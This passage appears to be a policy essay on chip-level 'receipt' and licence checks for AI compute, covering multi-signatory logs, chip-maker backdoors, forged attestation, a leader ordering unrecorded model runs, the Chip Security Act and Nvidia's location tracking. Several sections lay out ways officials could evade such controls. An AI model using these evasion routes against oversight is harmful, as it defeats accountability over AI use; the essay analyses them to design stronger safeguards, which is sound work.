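| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

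Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, are mainly worried about governments that abuse operating licences to punish someone. They suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so that all of them would have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips. For receipts this would be the worst choice, because the minister would need only the most obliging signatory. Their alternative, in which every approver must sign, gives each one a veto. In general, when a chip requires k of n signatures, n − k + 1 signatories can block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

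The table assumes that the signatories decide independently. If all five are in the same capital, a government that can compel one can probably compel the rest.

### Licences saved up in advance

A ministry would need to stockpile 384 of Petrie's 7.7-day example licences to run eight chips for a year. A ministry with 10,000 chips requests that many every seven hours. But each licence names one chip, so a regulator who counted requests per chip would see 48 times as many for those eight chips as for the others.

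Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. This limits the stockpile of licences without removing it, because honest owners need a reserve to avoid interruptions. With two spare licences, a chip could keep running for about 15 days after its current one expired. Because the remedy relies on attestation, it also depends on the company that vouches for the chip's keys.

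Receipts for single requests are hard to save up because each one is tied to a fresh nonce and a particular job, so staff could get one early only by logging the request early. Session receipts are easier to abuse. Staff could open a session, leave the chip switched on and use the session weeks later, when nobody would connect that use to the original log entry. The designer could prevent this by making the cycle counter run whenever the chip has power, even if it is idle. An hour-long session would then run out in about an hour, or somewhat longer at a lower clock speed, without a trusted clock.

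### The chip maker's two powers

If a chip maker signed firmware without the receipt check, every chip that installed it could run models without a receipt, and outsiders would not see this if the maker sent the file to only one customer. Petrie notes that a thief could steal the signing key or one employee could slip in a back door. The web had a similar failure in 2011, when hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

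The maker also controls the evidence, because it certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify these keys could produce a valid report of any software without having a chip. The ministry could run altered firmware while a committee received valid reports that it was running the approved version. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country, and suggests involving more keys so that no single company can vouch for a machine by itself.

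Petrie's separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit a thief who stole one key to one batch. They would not protect against the maker, which holds all the keys. Revoking keys would not protect against the maker either, if only the maker can revoke them.

Requiring other parties to sign firmware as well is more effective. Aarne and Petrie describe a guarantee processor that accepts an update only if every approver in a fixed group has signed it, with the approvers' public keys installed during assembly. Updates expire after about three months, which stops owners from staying on an old version with a known flaw. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current version. One approver could still secretly find a flaw and refuse to sign the repair so that it can keep using the flaw. Requiring four signatures out of five would reduce that risk, because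 blocking a repair would then take two approvers.

A compelled maker could instead build the back door into the silicon. Open designs are meant to expose this, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish theirs for security components, but publication may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two public American encryption standards. They propose that rival states design the parts together and justify every choice. If that proved impossible, all data could pass through two processors, one from each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Baker and colleagues add that an inspector has to confirm that a published component controls the chip and isn't a decoy beside the real control circuits. They also propose taking apart some chips and reading the start-up firmware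 directly, since malicious firmware could report a false hash of itself.

Inspecting finished chips works much better if customers get theirs at random. Suppose inspectors take apart one chip in a thousand, and the maker wants eight altered chips to reach a ministry that is buying 1% of a production run. If the maker can choose which chips to send, it alters eight, and the inspectors have a 0.8% chance of finding one. If the chips go out at random, the maker has to alter about 800 to expect eight to arrive, and the chance of discovery rises to 55%. Aarne and Petrie recommend both inspection and random allocation, though neither protects against a special firmware file.

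### A foreign state that owns the chips

A foreign government that buys such chips doesn't hold the keys needed to forge receipts or sign firmware, so the check would stop its ministries from using those chips without a record. But the check would also let the log's home country see when those ministries used AI and cut them off, so few governments would buy the chips if they had a choice.

Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement for licences. The owner chooses a few of its own chips to approve requests, and the other side monitors everything that goes in or out of them. The other side learns about every approval but can't refuse one. The equivalent for receipts would be a log that the buying state runs, with witnesses from several other countries. The state could make false entries but couldn't delete anything later.

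The state could also report some chips as lost and go on using them. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and propose refusing licences to missing chips. A log could likewise reject entries that name a lost chip. The receipt would then act as a licence in that one case, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. They also suggest that chips record when they are switched on and off, so that the owner has to explain any gaps to an inspector. None of these measures would reveal a secret data centre full of chips without the check, and Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be hard to prove that no government has one.

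*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing that chips for a training run shared by several states start only after all the parties have cryptographically approved the workload. This suits a single very large job that all of them have negotiated in advance, but few ministries would let rival states approve each of their daily requests.

### When the head of government gives the order

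Suppose the minister's plan has succeeded and the minister, now head of government, tells a domestic lab to run its best model and leave no record. The lab, the log's operator, all the log's witnesses and the chip maker are in the same country, and the government can compel each of them and forbid them to talk about it.

A leader could get past the check with one order to the lab and one to the chip maker. The maker would sign firmware without the check for eight chips and certify that they are running the ordinary version. Alternatively, the log operator and the witnesses could sign a hidden history, and the chips would run their usual firmware with valid receipts. The leader could also let the lab log the request truthfully and then classify the log, which might look legitimate. The table shows how well the proposed remedies work, first against people acting on their own and then against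 a leader's orders.

| Remedy | Corrupt log operator | Corrupt chip maker | Head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several signatories for receipts, all in one country | Works unless enough of them join in | No effect | Fails, since the order goes to all of them |
| Witnesses in several countries | Works | No effect | Works against hidden histories if few enough witnesses are at home |
| Separate keys for each batch | Limits the damage from a stolen key | No effect | Fails |
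| Open design and inspection of samples | No effect | May expose altered silicon, but not special firmware | The same, if the inspectors are foreign |
| Signatures from several countries on firmware | No effect | Works | Works |
| Encrypted copy of each request in an archive | Preserves the text | No effect | Works only if the archive and the key are abroad |

Keeping some of the keys in other countries therefore matters more than having many keys. Suppose there are five signatories, two at home and one in each of three other countries, and the chips require four signatures on every checkpoint and every firmware release. To get a hidden history signed alongside the public one, the leader would need three dishonest signatories, but has only the two at home. Signing special firmware would take four. No single foreign government could shut down the country's chips, because two signatories would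 have to refuse to sign.

However, any two of those foreign governments could do it together, and a country would have to accept this before it knew who its future leaders or allies would be. Ansari rates cryptographic control by several parties as speculative, the lowest of four grades for technical readiness, and notes that schemes for sharing the power to disable chips are only concepts, with no detailed design.

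Foreign witnesses would not defeat the order to classify the log, because they never read the entries. Their signatures would still let a later court check whether the entries it received were complete and unaltered. If the operator had destroyed the entries, the last checkpoint would show how many were missing. A foreign copy of the log, with the names encrypted, would preserve the entries themselves.

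The arrangement has to be in place before the order, and it covers only chips that contain the check. If the lab keeps a readable copy of the weights, the leader can have it run on eight older chips, and signatures or key shares held abroad won't prevent this. Any record would then depend on one of the people who carried out the order coming forward, and on somebody outside the government's reach receiving the report. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them.

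## Getting such chips built, sold and installed

Safeguards in the chip matter only if chips with the check run a large part of the world's AI. For a receipt check to cover most frontier inference, somebody would have to publish a full design, a law or a large group of buyers would have to demand it, and the companies that make most accelerators would have to build it. Somebody would also have to run logs and witnesses for millions of chips, and the older chips would have to wear out. By early December 2026 there was still no full design. Nvidia had started doing something simpler, verifying where its chips are, and the US Congress was close to making that kind of check compulsory for exports.

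### How long it would take

Petrie estimates three to six months for a firmware licence, but that covers little more than writing the code. Published estimates come to about a year with testing and release included. For versions that need new circuits, published estimates are 18 months to four years for development, then about four more years for the new chips to spread. The total is five and a half to eight years, compared with the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne expect for a guarantee processor. A receipt check would probably take longer than a licence check of the same kind because it has to match every log entry with a job.

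How quickly the new chips take over depends on how fast the world's stock of accelerators grows. Suppose that from a certain day, makers under the rule put the check in every chip they sell and supply 80% of new computing power, while makers outside the rule supply the rest. Suppose also that a fifth of the computing power installed before that day retires each year. If the total stays level, 40% of it is new after two years, and 32% has the check. If the total doubles annually, it is four times its original size after two years. The surviving 60% of the old computing power then makes up 15% of the total, so 85% is new and 68% has the check.

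| Years after the start | Share with the check, level fleet | Share with the check, doubling fleet | Old computing power still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% | 80% |
| 2 | 32% | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | 48% | 76% | 40% |
| 4 | 64% | 79% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Once development ended, the check would cover half the fleet in about 13 months if the fleet's computing power doubled every year, and in a little over three years if it stayed level. If makers began work in January 2027, the check would reach half the fleet in about August 2029 in the quickest case (18 months of development and a doubling fleet) and in early 2034 in the slowest. It might cover frontier models sooner than other work, because developers tend to run their largest models on their newest machines.

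These percentages are a poor guide to how hard it would be for the minister, who needs eight chips, to find ones without the check. After three years of doubling, only 24% of the fleet would lack the check, but the fleet would be eight times its original size. The computing power without the check would be 1.9 times the fleet's total on the starting day, and most of it would come from the makers outside the rule.

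The 80% is a guess, and the rule itself could lower it. American law cannot compel Chinese companies such as Huawei to change the accelerators they make. If buyers who disliked the check switched to these companies, and the companies came to supply half of new computing power, the check would never cover most of the world's fleet, even after the old chips were retired.

A firmware update could add the receipt check to chips already sold, but only if the owner installs it. Makers could press owners to do so by making the check a condition of partnership, support or the next shipment. Nvidia reportedly requires cloud providers to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Such conditions would work on a company that wants more chips next year, but not on a smuggler or on staff who already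 have the eight chips they need.

### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that eight members of the House, from both parties, introduced on 15 May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that it would require chipmakers to build location-verification technology into chips before exporting them. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, originally wanted something broader. Reuters reported that he planned to have regulators write rules both for tracking chips after sale and for stopping chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The start-up rule would have been close to Petrie's firmware design.

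*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibited any feature able to disable a chip's functions without due process, and that deferred measures such as chip slowdowns until after a feasibility study. A court might well find a receipt check illegal under such wording, because the check stops the chip whenever a receipt is missing, without anyone deciding that it should.

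The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). A "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the examples include periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department decides which kind to require, so it could carry out the Act by sending auditors, without any chipmaker changing its firmware.

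The committee's text also gave the department longer than the original bill did:

| Step | Deadline in May 2025 | Deadline in March 2026 | Date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
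| Department requires the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman objects to the delays and to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The assessment of stronger mechanisms matters most for a receipt check, since it is the only step at which officials might consider checking what chips run. But the Act applies only to chips exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where an American official or the head of an American lab would most likely use them.

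### Can makers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives, who never put anything in writing, reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

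Other evidence also supports Foster. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. It also objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology be validated at global scale before the law requires it, because the associations oppose the deployment that would validate it. Google's parent, Alphabet, already tracks the location of its AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

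The method with the most support for locating a chip relies on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that is repeated in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not a ministry's data centre from an office across town.

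CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) concludes that timed checks plus physical inspections would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. It also describes significant shortcomings that CSET thinks policymakers have neglected. CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the government mandates any, and having a certified third party, not the chip maker, run the servers.

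When the industry association objected, Nvidia already had a tool for monitoring data-centre chips, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. On 30 November 2026, with Congress about to question its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool to prove where the chips are. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the Commerce Department uses the records in audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. A single large data centre can hold that many. Nvidia did not give a start date or say whether the requirement covers equipment its customers already own.

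In the same week, on 3 December, Huang told a Senate hearing that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Shortly before the hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Scott had not previously backed the bills, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to join the package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. This year's text was still unpublished on 4 December, though expected within days. Faisal describes the chip provision as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is different from requiring a licence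 to operate or a log of use.

In November Foster said that a stricter bill would follow in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced chips and a check before a chip could connect. That bill would be closer to a receipt scheme than anything now before Congress, but it would still record permission to use a chip and not what the chip did.

### Off-switches and the buyers who fear them

Nvidia now supports tracking, but in 2025 it publicly opposed off-switches. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would look for. He said features for finding or wiping a lost phone are different because the phone's owner turns them on and controls them.

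Reber's cautionary example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. It is closer to a receipt check than an off-switch is, because a receiving Clipper chip would not decrypt a message unless it came with a valid data field, which let officials recover the key. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that only a 16-bit checksum protected the field. Random guessing would produce a fake that the chip accepted after about 65,000 attempts, or roughly 42 minutes. Nobody could guess a modern signature that way, but Clipper's check failed on a small detail even though government experts had designed the chip.

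Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American AI experts' claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Chip Security Act was still only a bill, but it had already given a foreign government grounds to question a chip on sale. The worry persisted in December 2026, when the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), reminded readers that Fleet Intelligence is neither a built-in GPS locator nor a remote shutdown system.

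Governments that aren't rivals of the United States also have reason to worry. If a country ran its tax office and hospitals on these imported chips, whoever signs the receipts could stop signing them during a dispute and blame a technical fault.

Open designs solve part of this, since they make a hidden off-switch much harder to include. But a receipt check is an off-switch that the maker discloses, and publishing the design doesn't reduce the power of the people who hold the keys. A buyer who fears being cut off would care more about who can sign. Having the buying state run the log while other countries supply the witnesses would address that fear better than publishing the design.

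### What a buyer might get in return

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, makes a more commercial case. It compares the AI market with the used-car market before odometers, when buyers were wary because sellers knew far more about how worn a car was. Chips that can prove what they have run would let a data centre show a customer that nobody had altered a job, or let a developer show, without revealing a model, that it had passed a safety test. IFP also expects such chips to make exports easier, since a government could allow wide sales if it could rely on conditions of use that stay with the hardware.

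IFP doubts that companies will build this on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. It proposes a three-year, openly published research programme costing about $30 million, roughly the price of 1,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. The programme would produce a prototype tested in realistic conditions, which industry would then turn into a product. Even if the programme began in January 2027 and industry needed no time to develop the product, the changeover would end between late 2032 and late 2033, based on Petrie and Aarne's replacement times.

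Easier exports already give resellers an incentive to install checks on chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with an office in Malaysia, told the trade magazine CRN that customers who had passed proper screening now faced another layer of checks. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at the company, said it would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

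That bargain works for location because the office that grants export licences wants to know where chips are, but the office has shown no similar interest in what a foreign ministry asks a model. A buyer would need some other reason to accept log receipts, most likely access to a model. A developer that does not release its weights could agree to install a frontier model in a foreign government's own building on condition that the chips there require receipts. IFP similarly suggests exporting models that run only on chips with such guarantees. The government would get a better model than any it could download, and the developer would get some protection against misuse it could not see.

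The obvious domestic buyer is the minister's own department, which does not want to be monitored. But Parliament approves the department's budget and could refuse to pay for accelerators without the receipt check. This rule would be easier to pass than a law for the whole industry, and it would cover the machines most likely to matter in the minister's case. Staff who wanted to avoid the check would then have to use an outside machine without it, which the budget rule could not prevent.

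### Receipts on a chip that reports its location

A chip that answers timed location checks already has part of what a receipt check needs: a private key that nobody should be able to copy, firmware that signs fresh random numbers, and a server that keeps track of the chip. But in a location check the chip proves something to an outsider, whereas in a receipt check an outsider has to prove something to the chip before it will run a model. Makers would therefore have to add the whole receipt check to the firmware, and only its signature code would be largely familiar work.

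Location records would not reveal the minister's session, because the ministry's 10,000 chips would be in the right building whatever they ran. An owner who unplugged the network to avoid a location check would also keep a working chip, because the March text requires a report when a check fails but does not require the chip to stop. A chip that needed receipts would run nothing until the connection came back.

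The two checks would be more useful together. A log entry identifies a chip by its number, and the location register would show that the chip was in the ministry's data centre rather than a warehouse abroad. Each time the chip answered the location server, it could also send the number of receipts it had accepted and a running hash of the entries, which would expose a hidden log. An 8-byte count, a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature would add 104 bytes to each answer, or about 10 megabytes a day for 100,000 chips answering once daily. CSET's independent operator could compare the counts and hashes with the public log without entering the building, and a mismatch could reach investigators within a day, while the minister's plan might still be under way.
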